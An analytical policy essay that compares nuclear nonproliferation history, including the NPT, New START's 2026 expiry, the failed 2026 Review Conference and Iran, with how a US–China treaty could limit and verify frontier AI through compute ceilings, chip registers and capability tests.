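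If Gavin is right, the two regimes were more clearly separated in treaties than in American policy. A missile that counted towards a SALT ceiling could also help persuade an ally not to build a bomb. His list of tools includes arms control treaties. There is still a case for separate instruments, but the two regimes could interfere with each other. Under SALT, the United States accepted rough equality with the Soviet Union, and so gave up some of the superiority that had made its guarantees easier to believe.

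The NPT's share of the credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons also becomes harder to judge. Gavin (2019), in *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age*, says recent scholarship has done much to undermine the grand-bargain account, partly by showing how much else the United States did to stop that spread.

Julia Macdonald, one of the reviewers, wonders what would not count as inhibition, since the list already includes civilian nuclear cooperation, short-range nuclear weapons on allied territory and plans for a shared NATO nuclear force. An American bomb in West Germany might have been there to reassure the Germans, to stop a Soviet tank army, or both. Gavin accepts that historians need to do more research to connect some of these policies to nonproliferation. For now, his argument is strongest where documents show that officials gave nonproliferation as their reason.

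Röhrlich, another reviewer, thinks scholars sometimes exaggerate how consistent the policy was. While promoting the NPT, the Johnson administration claimed in background papers that every American government since the war had tried to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. It left out Atoms for Peace, the 1950s programme that exported nuclear technology and, many historians think, helped spread the means to make bombs.

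### Parity and the German question

Nuti agrees that the superpowers colluded but thinks these theories reverse cause and effect. In his account, the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike the United States helped cause their cooperation on nonproliferation.

While the United States was almost invulnerable, it could share nuclear weapons with its allies at little risk to itself. The Eisenhower administration did so after the crises of 1956 and 1957 had strained NATO, and by 1960 a congressional committee found that American control of some of the weapons in Europe was dangerously weak. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, a war that began with one of those weapons could destroy the United States too. The crises over Berlin and Cuba made Washington and Moscow more aware of the danger, and preventing war became more important than pleasing allies. Pierre Gallois, a French air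 force general, had drawn the opposite conclusion and suggested that Washington encourage its European allies to build their own bombs, but Nuti says this was too risky to consider.

Nuti also thinks Moscow's main worry was West Germany rather than China. The historian Balazs Szalontai found a document in which a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations said the NPT was directed against West Germany. The diplomat said an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, but a West German one would raise the danger of a third world war. The Soviet Union did not criticise India's 1974 nuclear test. West Germany had signed the treaty by then, and a nuclear India might help balance China.

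*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a similar view from Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were mutually vulnerable and both saw an interest in limiting further proliferation.

Vulnerability explains the timing better than parity does, because the Soviet Union was still well behind in long-range weapons when the treaty opened for signature. It also fits Coe and Vaynman's theory better than Nuti allows. In the calculation above, *B* is what a patron loses when its ally gets a bomb. An ally that might start a nuclear war is a much bigger liability to a patron whose own cities can be hit, so Soviet missiles would have raised *B* even if France had been fully cooperative. The German evidence is harder to reconcile with the theory, because it suggests that Moscow cared much more about particular newcomers than about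 proliferation in general.

Neither explanation covers all the earlier cooperation. Röhrlich asks how the founding of the IAEA between 1953 and 1957 and the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 fit in, since both came before China's test. Nicholas Miller, writing in the 2015 forum, doubts that either superpower was planning very far ahead. Their technological lead was greatest in the 1950s, when they did little to protect it. They finished the NPT after the shock of China's test, and Washington pushed for the suppliers' group after India's. He describes the great powers as "learning on the job", which is compatible with Coe and Vaynman's view that bad experiences with allies changed those powers' minds.

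### Pakistan and other exceptions

In January 1980, weeks after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, US defense secretary Harold Brown told Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping that Pakistan's attempts to get a nuclear programme had been the big American problem with the country. The United States still objected, he said, but "we will now set that aside for the time being". It needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army. Brands cites the declassified record of this remark as a reason to doubt that American opposition was as steady as some scholars claim.

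The main reply to this kind of objection is a 2015 article by Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller on Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, three friendly states that built nuclear weapons despite American efforts to stop them. They argue that in each case Washington then fell back on a deal in which the state would not test a weapon or declare that it had one. An open test might have weakened the Nonproliferation Treaty and provoked the state's neighbours, so they see keeping the bomb hidden as a continuation of nonproliferation policy. Brands thinks American pressure helped keep South Africa from unveiling its weapons before it gave them up.

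The reply better describes what Washington did after it had failed than it shows how hard Washington had tried. Macdonald suspects that the United States would have gone further had its partners been less valuable, for example by making fighter sales to Israel conditional on Israel signing the NPT. Nuti prefers Rabinowitz's own earlier book, which describes presidents giving up some nonproliferation goals for other aims, and Ronald Reagan in particular putting the contest with Moscow first. He finds that the Soviet Union made similar choices. After its relations with Pakistan soured over Afghanistan, Moscow was willing to tolerate an Indian attack on Pakistan's nuclear facilities.

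Nuti concludes that both superpowers pursued nonproliferation only when nothing more urgent was at stake. That is slightly overstated, because in the 1970s the United States put pressure on South Korea and Taiwan even though both were front-line allies in the Cold War. Leverage may explain better than urgency why Washington treated Pakistan differently in 1980, since South Korea and Taiwan depended on Washington for their defence, whereas Washington was asking Pakistan for help.

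### What joint enforcement requires

These theories imply that rivals will enforce a ban together only if each loses more when its own friends cross the threshold (*B*) than it gives up to stop them (*K*). American opinion on this point is shifting. Chevreuil (2026), in *Friendly Proliferation*, dates the re-examination of the old exchange of American protection for nuclear restraint to Donald Trump's first administration. Montgomery and Yoshihara (2026) compare the risks of a Japanese bomb, including Chinese attack or coercion, under "managed" and "unmanaged" proliferation. Dalton (2026) calls it "wishful thinking" that nuclear weapons would solve such countries' security problems. Supporters of friendly bombs think that *B* has fallen or that guarantees have made *K* too high. Bell and colleagues (2023) expect *K* to rise in any case, because the United States will have to "pay more" for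 nonproliferation deals as its sources of influence decline.

Each rival also has to believe the other is keeping its side of the deal. A bomb programme takes years and large plants, so if one rival helps a client state build one, the other has time to notice and respond. Open cooperation on sanctions is another sign of good faith, but it has become rarer. The Quincy Institute says Russia and China now undermine sanctions they once supported.

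The enforcers must also be able to stop a determined newcomer. Coe and Vaynman assume that only the superpowers can do this, but Nuti disputes it, pointing to Israel's attacks on reactors in Iraq and Syria. A third state that can help enforce the ban is useful, but one that can supply the technology, as Pakistan did, is a much bigger concern.

The number of holdouts also has to stay small, and it could rise suddenly. If several states came to doubt that their neighbours would be stopped, each would have more reason to build nuclear weapons, and the enforcers would have more states to stop just as their promises were losing credibility. Sweden's position in 1963 is a mild example of how one state's decision can depend on another's.

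Coe and Vaynman built their theory for two superpowers, and Macdonald asks whether China would share the Soviet Union's interest in collusion. The same question matters for any AI bargain between Washington and Beijing. A third leading power makes free riding easier. If the United States and Russia were already restraining newcomers, China could get most of the benefit without offending its own partners. The United States or Russia could likewise leave the work to the other two.

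## Whether restraint by the leaders sustains restraint by others

Most states that forgo nuclear weapons needed little pressure from the superpowers to do so. Many of their governments say their restraint is conditional on disarmament by the states that already have nuclear weapons. If they mean it, the two regimes depend on each other, and the end of the treaties limiting arsenals should in time weaken nonproliferation.

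### What Article VI obliges

Article VI of the NPT commits every party, nuclear or not, to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament. A government could meet the literal terms of this duty without ever agreeing to anything. In 1996 the International Court of Justice held unanimously, in a non-binding advisory opinion, that states must also bring negotiations on nuclear disarmament to a conclusion.

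The vagueness goes back to the drafting. Ireland, which sponsored the 1961 UN resolution calling for a treaty, had a simple nonproliferation agreement in mind. Some governments later wanted to link the duties of nonproliferation and disarmament explicitly. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT*, the American and Soviet drafters refused because they feared that linkage would block progress on both. By 1965 the negotiators understood that the treaty would contain no specific disarmament steps. Chatham House's *Disarmament as Politics* recounts that Jorge Castañeda, the Mexican ambassador who introduced the wording of Article VI in September 1967, called it an "imperfect obligation".

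Nothing in the text of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty releases a state from its promise not to acquire nuclear weapons if the five nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals. But it can respond politically, by withdrawing under Article X or by refusing to do more than the treaty requires.

### The promises of 1995, 2000 and 2010

In 1995, when the treaty's members had to decide how long it would continue, the non-nuclear states had their best chance to demand something in return for their restraint. Many wanted to make the extension conditional on progress towards disarmament. *A subtle call to greatness* describes how the American delegation outmanoeuvred a large majority of the world's states and won an indefinite, unconditional extension. The conference also agreed on a list of disarmament measures, and the review conferences of 2000 and 2010 added more.

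| Year | Commitment | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Complete a test ban treaty by 1996 | Finished on time, but still not in force |
| 1995 | Start talks at once on a ban on producing fissile material for weapons | Formal talks have never begun |
| 2000 | An "unequivocal undertaking" by the five to eliminate their arsenals | No date and no plan |
| 2000 | Preserve the ABM Treaty and bring START II, a 1993 US–Russian treaty, into force | The US left the ABM Treaty in 2002; START II never took effect |
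| 2010 | A 64-point action plan, including further cuts in all types of nuclear weapons | The US and Russia met New START's limits by 2018; China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2019 |

The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that an assessment of American compliance should start from the commitments made at earlier conferences, because they shaped what the other parties could justifiably expect.

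By 2017 many non-nuclear states had lost patience. In July of that year, 122 governments voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids its members to make, possess, host, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. It entered into force in January 2021 and has more than 70 parties. Its supporters wanted one rule for every state and wanted to stigmatise the weapons of those that refused to join.

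Although they believed the promise made to them had been broken, they kept their side of the bargain and promised again, in stronger terms, not to acquire nuclear weapons. This suggests that their restraint did not depend on the other side keeping its promise.

### A price or an argument?

This behaviour fits a rival explanation, in which states go without nuclear weapons because they feel safer that way and cite Article VI because it is useful in debate. A government that does not want tougher inspections can complain about American warheads without giving its real reason. If most states mainly want their neighbours to stay non-nuclear, as Coe and Vaynman assume, the size of the superpowers' arsenals matters little to them.

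The historical record mostly supports this explanation. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) put the combined American and Soviet arsenals at nearly 38,000 warheads in 1970 and more than 62,000 in 1985, yet dozens of states joined the treaty in those years. Only North Korea has withdrawn, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, and it did so after the deep cuts of the 1990s.

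In a 2016 statistical study, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig found no relationship between the size of the American arsenal and other states' decisions to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. He also found no relationship between the size of the arsenal and votes on nonproliferation in the UN Security Council.

However, warhead totals may be the wrong measure. A policy brief from the Belfer Center argues that non-nuclear states judge compliance with Article VI less by reductions than by policies that suggest the five intend to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. A government that retires thousands of surplus warheads while ordering a new generation of missiles might get little credit for the cuts. A study of arsenal size could then find no effect even if other states cared a great deal about disarmament.

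In *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, Knopf sorted the arguments on both sides into five groups: security, institutions, norms, domestic politics and psychology. The grouping is useful because the mechanisms can have opposing effects. For example, deep American cuts might strengthen officials abroad who favour strict inspections but also worry an ally that relies on American protection. Knopf concluded that signs of commitment to disarmament tend to increase support for nonproliferation, but that progress on disarmament would not be enough to make the regime effective because so many other factors affect states' decisions.

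Kroenig and Knopf may both be largely right, because restraint can mean declining to build a bomb or helping to stop others from building one. A government with no interest in nuclear weapons will not start a programme because New START has expired. It might still become less willing to accept an Additional Protocol, enforce sanctions or vote against a violator. Kroenig's result on Security Council votes is some evidence against even this weaker effect. But the Council has only fifteen members, five of them nuclear powers, so it is a poor sample of states without nuclear weapons.

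Opinions on linkage also tend to follow opinions on arms control. Scheinman (2021), a former American envoy for the NPT, observed that supporters of arms control are "generally bullish on linkage". That is a reason to look for evidence in what states do, and several events in 2026 are relevant.

### New START expires

New START allowed one extension of up to five years, which the United States and Russia used in 2021. When Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, Moscow said it would still observe the numerical limits. Putin later offered to keep observing them after the treaty expired, to allow time for a new agreement. Trump turned the offer down, according to Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

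On 5 February 2026, the day New START expired, Trump wrote that American experts should instead work on "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty". The next day Tom DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said in Geneva that the United States was prepared to expand its forces if the president ordered it. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said on 12 February that Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States did. All three statements appear in the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). US secretary of state Marco Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control that would include China, but by December no negotiations had begun with Russia or China.

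The immediate effect on other NPT members was the loss of a legal commitment, not a change in the weapons, so 2026 is a better test of whether they care about signs of intent than of whether they care about arsenal size.

### Why the Review Conference failed

NPT members met in New York less than three months later. On 22 May, after four weeks of talks, the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that they had not reached consensus on a final document.

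The immediate cause was a dispute between the United States and Iran. The contested paragraph, reproduced in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), expressed serious concern about unresolved breaches of safeguards and ended by stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". It was the only paragraph in the last draft still in brackets, which diplomats use to mark text that has not been agreed. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, that the American delegation insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Viet called the paragraph "a very important reason" for the impasse, but noted difficulties in more than one section. He chose not to put the document forward, so no country had to block it in public.

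Disarmament had been a separate struggle, and the non-nuclear states had mostly lost it before the last day. The five nuclear-weapon states disagreed about almost everything else but worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists the passages that negotiators removed or weakened:

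- a reference to a successor to New START
- a moratorium on producing fissile material for weapons
- no first use of nuclear weapons
- the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely

The remaining text called for "constructive dialogue" that could help future arms control discussions. But the majority kept a passage supporting the test ban, despite American opposition.

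If the non-nuclear states would cooperate only in return for disarmament, this was an obvious moment for them to refuse. They do not seem to have done so. Afterwards Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa complained that the nuclear-weapon states had been inflexible, and pointed out how flexible many non-nuclear states had been. The American delegate said the United States had been ready to accept the final draft.

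Weak disarmament language probably mattered less directly. Elbahtimy, who followed the last day in New York, found widespread indifference to the draft among the treaty's traditional supporters. They expected little from the document, so they had little reason to press Washington and Tehran for a compromise. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, puts more of the blame on the five nuclear-weapon states and argues that none of them can credibly claim to be complying with Article VI. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls the Iran conflict the primary cause, though it adds that the talks might otherwise have failed over something else. Russia had already objected to text on North Korea and on the Ukrainian nuclear plant it occupies at Zaporizhzhia.

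Earlier conferences also give reason for caution about attributing these failures to disputes over disarmament. The 2015 conference failed over a proposed meeting on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and the 2022 conference failed over the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. The 1980 and 1990 conferences broke down mainly over disarmament, especially the lack of a test ban. But the 1985 conference reached consensus when arsenals were close to their peak, because the United States and the Soviet Union set aside their differences to protect the treaty.

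That kind of cooperation was missing in 2026. After the main document failed, the United States tried to save a section on improving the review process by having it adopted separately, but Russia and China objected. The five could not agree on how to treat a state accused of breaking the rules, though they could still act together to avoid new duties for themselves.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, noted after the conference that all legal obligations under the treaty remained in force. She also warned the five nuclear-weapon states that it was wrong to assume others would keep their nonproliferation commitments if the five ignored disarmament. Her warning is a plain statement of the linkage claim, but it was a prediction, and no member has yet confirmed it by leaving the treaty.

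### Iran: inside the treaty, mostly outside inspection

Iran is the member most likely to leave, so its reasons matter. In 2018 the United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal, which was meant to constrain Iranian enrichment until 2030. Iran began to expand its programme in 2019, and the Stimson Center's *Iran begins nuclear standoff by suspending cooperation with IAEA* attributes the expansion to the US withdrawal and to Israeli attacks on Iranian scientists and facilities. In 2021 Iran started enriching uranium to 60 per cent and backing away from the Additional Protocol, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank critical of Tehran. The United States and Russia extended New START that year, so the treaty's expiry cannot have caused these steps.

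In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities during a twelve-day war, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. It later agreed to let inspectors return to its nuclear sites, but abandoned the agreement in November 2025, hours after the agency demanded a full account of Iran's uranium (The Week's *Iran’s dangerous stalemate* (2025)). A second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Nuclear facilities came under attack again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

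Inspectors have still not returned to the Iranian sites bombed in 2025. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that in the quarter before the IAEA board met in November 2026, they visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the board that the agency had lacked "continuity of knowledge" about Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. Once inspectors lose track of material in this way, they have to count it again and work out whether any of it went elsewhere in the meantime.

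The IAEA puts Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent at 440.9 kilograms, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or ten and a half significant quantities, which is consistent with IAEA director general Rafael Grossi's estimate that it could be enough for ten bombs. Under the idealised assumptions of the earlier enrichment table, material for one bomb would require about 42 kilograms of the stock and 110 SWU of further enrichment. A plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year could do that in eight days.

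Iran would need a working enrichment plant to do it. The 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three plants known to be operating. But Iran had declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing started. The IAEA still does not know exactly where that plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

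Iran is still legally a member of the NPT. It told the IAEA in November that it would fully resume its safeguards obligations when conditions allowed, but could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites. On 23 November the head of the Iranian parliament's national security committee said that bills to leave the treaty were ready and that parliament would pass one quickly if the leadership decided to leave (Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026)). Iran has made such threats several times since 2004, as FDD notes, so the bills alone do not show that it is about to leave. In September another member of the committee said that senior officials had ruled out withdrawal. He thought Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon, according to the Egyptian news site Vetogate.

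At the Review Conference, Iran's delegate accused the United States, Britain and France of violating Article VI by keeping their arsenals. That grievance seems not to be the main motive for Iran's talk of withdrawing from the NPT, since the debate in Tehran is about security. Mousavian, a former Iranian nuclear negotiator, writes that the country has learned that "compliance does not guarantee security". Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association, in an article by Common Dreams, links the talk of withdrawal to the US strikes on facilities under IAEA safeguards.

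The attacks cannot fully explain Iran's conduct, since it was restricting inspections four years before the first one. Western governments also see no civilian purpose in its enrichment to 60 per cent. Still, each of Iran's main steps away from the inspectors followed a broken deal, an attack or pressure from the IAEA board, and none followed a change in the size of any country's nuclear arsenal. Restraint by the nuclear powers may matter to a state like Iran, but the kind that matters seems to be keeping agreements and not attacking it.

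### One dialogue for both problems

Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the last point of Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". On paper, the same talks would cover both risks among the leading nuclear states and the spread of weapons to new ones.

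The leaders promised little. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, and Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). "Reducing nuclear risks" can mean hotlines and warnings of missile tests, without any limit on weapons. A joint statement by all five nuclear-weapon states in 2022 went further, naming a world without nuclear weapons as the ultimate goal. The five states have also held their own talks since 2010, most recently in October, but none has described the results, according to Arms Control Today's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

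In Shenzhen, Trump raised nuclear arms reductions. He told Fox News that morning that when he asks China to stop building, the Chinese ask whether he would give up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing" (Arms Control Association). The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said he saw no grounds to expect a formal dialogue on nuclear arms control, either with the United States alone or with the United States and China together. He said the summit might still bring a detailed discussion closer (Kommersant).

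The three governments thus promised talks on proliferation without agreeing to limit their own forces. This fits the view that rivals can oppose newcomers for their own reasons. But the three have not yet agreed on any joint action, and their declaration did not mention the war in Iran, the proliferation problem that divides them most.

### What ten months can show

No state left the NPT or tested a first bomb between New START's expiry in February and early December. That is enough to reject the idea that other states automatically stop forgoing nuclear weapons when the leaders have no treaty, but it is very little evidence about whether the treaty's expiry has a slower effect.

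If newcomers appear at random at the rate Gheorghe found after 1991, one in 24 years, the chance of seeing none in ten months is about 97 per cent. If the end of New START had tripled the rate, the chance would still be about 90 per cent. The absence of newcomers would have to last about thirteen years to be even three times as likely under the old rate as under the tripled one.

It will also be hard to separate the effects of New START's expiry from those of other events, such as the second war with Iran, which began 23 days later. The two regimes may also be weakening from a common cause. Russia's invasion of Ukraine led both to the dispute that caused the 2022 Review Conference to fail and to Putin's suspension of New START. Better relations between Washington and Moscow might have helped both regimes, even if neither regime affects the other.

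Evidence about linkage should appear in states' smaller decisions before another state builds a bomb. If linkage works as Knopf suggests, some states with no nuclear ambitions should become less willing to adopt Additional Protocols or enforce sanctions, and should cite the leaders' arsenals as the reason. The next Review Conference is in 2031, five years after New START expired.

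## What limits on the leading AI developers would have to count

The arsenal treaties set limits on units that satellites could see and inspectors could count. An agreement between the United States and China to limit frontier AI models would also need a unit that outsiders could count without learning too many secrets. The unit would have to keep its meaning as software improves and reflect how dangerous the models are. The table compares five candidates.

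| Unit | What outsiders can observe | Effect of software progress | Link to the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | An upper limit, from chips and electricity | The same compute trains a more capable model | Moderate |
| Installed chips | Large data centres and sales records | Each chip achieves more | Weak, because the same chips serve ordinary customers |
| Tested capabilities | Test results, if the developer cooperates | Small, if testers keep up with new ways of using a model | Strong for the dangers tested, none for the rest |
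| Pace of release | Public releases, but not use inside the company | Each release can be a bigger step | Weak |
| AI-run AI research | Very little without the developer's records | This research is itself a source of the progress | Strong for a runaway race, weak for misuse |

### Training compute

Regulators already classify AI models by training compute, the number of operations used to train them. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and a US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes making such a threshold an international ceiling. One of its eight authors belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development. The paper favors compute over other units on the grounds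 that it is objective and lets regulators act before a dangerous capability appears.

The compute used in a training run is:

*C = n × r × u × t*

Here *n* is the number of chips, *r* is the number of operations each can perform per second, *u* is the share of that speed it achieves in practice, and *t* is the time in seconds. Suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that. The run of 6 × 10²⁵ operations in the first section's example would then need about 19,000 chips running for 90 days.

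The developer knows all four values. A foreign government can estimate *n* and *r* from the size of the building and its power supply, but it cannot see how the developer divides the chips' time between training and other work. It can therefore estimate only an upper limit on how much training the data centre could have done.

Some proposals limit the speed of a cluster of chips instead. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁰ operations a second as a typical figure, alongside 10²⁵ operations for a training run. A cluster just under that speed limit, running at 40 per cent of its peak, could perform 10²⁵ operations in about three days, so the speed limit would hardly restrict training.

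The bigger problem is that better algorithms keep reducing the compute a given capability requires. If that amount halves every *h* years, a ceiling meant to hold capability at today's level has to fall too:

*ceiling after t years = starting ceiling ÷ 2^(t/h)*

If the ceiling starts at 10²⁶ operations and *h* is, for illustration, one year, the ceiling would have to fall to an eighth of its original level after three years and to about 10²³ after ten. About 30 of the chips in the example could perform that many operations in 90 days. A limit that began with a few giant companies would by then apply to small firms and university departments. The IAEA's figure of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 does not have to be lowered in a comparable way.

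SALT I had a milder version of this problem, since it froze the number of silos without limiting the warheads inside them. AI developers would have even more ways around a ceiling on training runs. They could let a model work longer on each question, run many copies together, or train a small model on a large model's answers.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel revise the threshold regularly. The panel could lower the ceiling whenever a model matched earlier results on a broad set of tests with less compute. They point to the AI Act, which lets the European Commission update its threshold without a vote of the full Parliament. Two rival governments would find such revisions harder to accept. SALT II took almost seven years to negotiate, and its ceilings changed only on dates set in the text. If an expert panel could lower the ceiling at any time, both governments might have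 to give up training runs that had been lawful the year before.

### Installed chips

A few factories make nearly all advanced chips, so governments could register each chip when it leaves the factory, track its resale and check who buys it. Large sites are also hard to hide. If each chip and its share of the cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, a cluster of 100,000 needs 140 megawatts, about as much as a small city. But a training run of 10²⁵ operations over 90 days needs only about 3,200 of these chips, and their 4.5 megawatts would not look unusual at an ordinary factory.

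An agreement would have to count computing power rather than chips, because a new chip may do the work of several old ones. START I is a precedent, since it limited the combined throw-weight of different missiles. Memory speed and the connections between chips also affect what a cluster can train, but Al Ramiah and colleagues think these measures are too complex and variable to serve as the main trigger.

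A cap on chips intended to limit training would also restrict every other use of AI. The chips that run models for customers can also train them, so a country with a large commercial industry would always be close to a large training run, the AI equivalent of nuclear latency. A million of the chips in the example could complete the run of 6 × 10²⁵ operations in under two days if fast links joined them all.

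One technical answer is to build chips that exchange data at high speed only within a small fixed group. Such chips could still run models for customers, but a large training run across many groups would be slow.

### Tested capabilities

A limit on what models can do would address the danger most directly. One sample rule in Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) would stop a training run if the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks reached a set level on an objective test. Cheaper training would not weaken this rule, because the rule applies however the developer reached that level.

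A test shows only the least a model can do. A tester who gives it better tools or instructions may get more out of it, and so may a user a year later. SALT II negotiators faced a similar uncertainty about how many warheads each missile carried, and the treaty counted every missile of a given type as carrying the most warheads that type had carried in a flight test. An AI treaty could likewise rate a model by the best result anyone had obtained with it. That would work less well if developers controlled the tests, because a limit on scores would give companies, which normally want high scores, a reason to want low ones.

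The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as proof. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares AI testing with the inspections under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles. The banned SS-20 looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, but their warheads were arranged differently, so inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, see no equivalent measurement for AI. Researchers are trying to infer a model's abilities from its internal workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

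Al Ramiah and colleagues raise another objection to using tests as the main trigger, which is that nobody can write a test for a danger nobody has thought of. They would use tests to adjust the compute ceiling, with a wide safety margin. Secrecy is also an obstacle, because a good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains information about making one, which neither government would want to share with the other.

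### Pace of release and AI-run research

Limits on pace also have nuclear precedents in Brezhnev's promise on Backfire production and SALT II's rule on new types of missile. That rule led to a dispute over what counted as new, and negotiators on AI would have the same problem because companies constantly update their models.

A minimum interval between releases would be easy to check and would give others time to prepare, for example by fixing security flaws that the next model could exploit. It would not limit the increase in capability from one model to the next, or what a company did with a model before releasing it. If the main danger is a race between laboratories, the most important models may be unreleased ones.

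Limits on the use of AI in AI research would address that race more directly. Developers already have their models write code and run experiments. If the models speed up research, the halving time *h* gets shorter and every other limit weakens faster. Over three years, a fixed compute ceiling becomes eight times looser if *h* is one year and 512 times looser if *h* is four months.

Automated AI research is also the hardest activity to observe. From outside, a data centre where AI agents improve a training algorithm looks the same as one where they write accounting software. Inspectors would need the company's internal records, and they would have to decide whether a programmer who accepts a model's suggestion is still doing the research. A more practical rule might limit the share of its computing power that a company gives to automated research. But inspectors would still have to rely on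 how the company labelled its computing work unless they could check what the chips were doing.

None of the five units would be enough alone. START I limited missiles, warheads and throw-weight, and an AI agreement would probably need a similar mix. The most workable mix seems to be a compute ceiling that testers help adjust, with a chip register to make cheating harder.

### Verifying chips and data centres

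Baker's study starts from the problem of verification, which could make an AI treaty infeasible even if governments agreed on its rules. It reviews the record of three kinds of nuclear agreement: nonproliferation treaties, the US–Soviet and US–Russian arms treaties, and test bans. The strongest verification system in each group has had no known major failure and detected the few known attempts at a serious violation. Earlier, weaker systems failed, most famously in Iraq.

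That record is encouraging, but it rests on few cases. If a system caught three out of three attempts, its true detection rate could still plausibly be as low as 37 per cent, because a system with that rate would catch all three about 5 per cent of the time. The record also leaves out any violations that inspectors missed, since nobody can count those.

For AI, Baker considers only large training runs on specialised chips and a method of checking them that draws on a proposal by Yonadav Shavit and uses mechanisms built into the chips. Each chip would occasionally save a compact record of the model weights in its memory. The developer would keep an account of its training runs, and inspectors would check the records from a sample of chips against this account. If a secret run used 1 per cent of the chips in a data centre, inspectors who examined 300 chips at random would have a 95 per cent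 chance of finding at least one used in that run, whether the site had 30,000 chips or 300,000.

Baker expects three obstacles and compares each with one that governments overcame in nuclear arms control:

- **Secrecy.** Companies and armed forces would fear spies and sabotage. But nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapons were based.
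- **Cost.** Baker's rough calculations put the direct cost of inspections at or below what states accept for nuclear safeguards. This assumes that the rules cover only compute-intensive work in data centres, and that developers cannot get around them with ordinary consumer chips.
- **Lack of precedent.** No inspectors have the legal authority to enter data centres for this purpose. Nuclear inspectors lacked it too at first, and each of the strongest systems grew out of a weaker one.

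Baker concludes that verification would become manageable if governments and companies developed affordable checks on chips that protect users' secrets, and set up a limited inspection system that they could expand quickly when the political will arose. By "manageable", Baker means that some nuclear verification system overcame a similar or greater difficulty. But Baker compares the obstacles one at a time, while an AI treaty would face all of them at once. Baker also notes that governments may accept less intrusion for AI than for nuclear weapons because they have so far given AI's dangers a lower priority.

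Al Ramiah and colleagues list eleven mechanisms, most of them from earlier work by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They include chip registers, checks on buyers, production quotas, and chips that stop working without a renewed licence. Some are not ready to use, and those that need hardware changes are the furthest behind. Registers and checks on buyers would need little new technology.

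Preparing to verify limits through new hardware would take roughly five years from a decision to begin, although software updates to existing chips might shorten this. Designing a new chip usually takes two years or more, and older chips must then become a small share of the world's computing power. If that total doubled every year, chips made before the change would still account for a quarter of it after two years and an eighth after three. The nuclear timetable was slower, with American and Soviet inspectors first visiting each other's missile sites in 1988, under the INF Treaty, sixteen years after SALT I.

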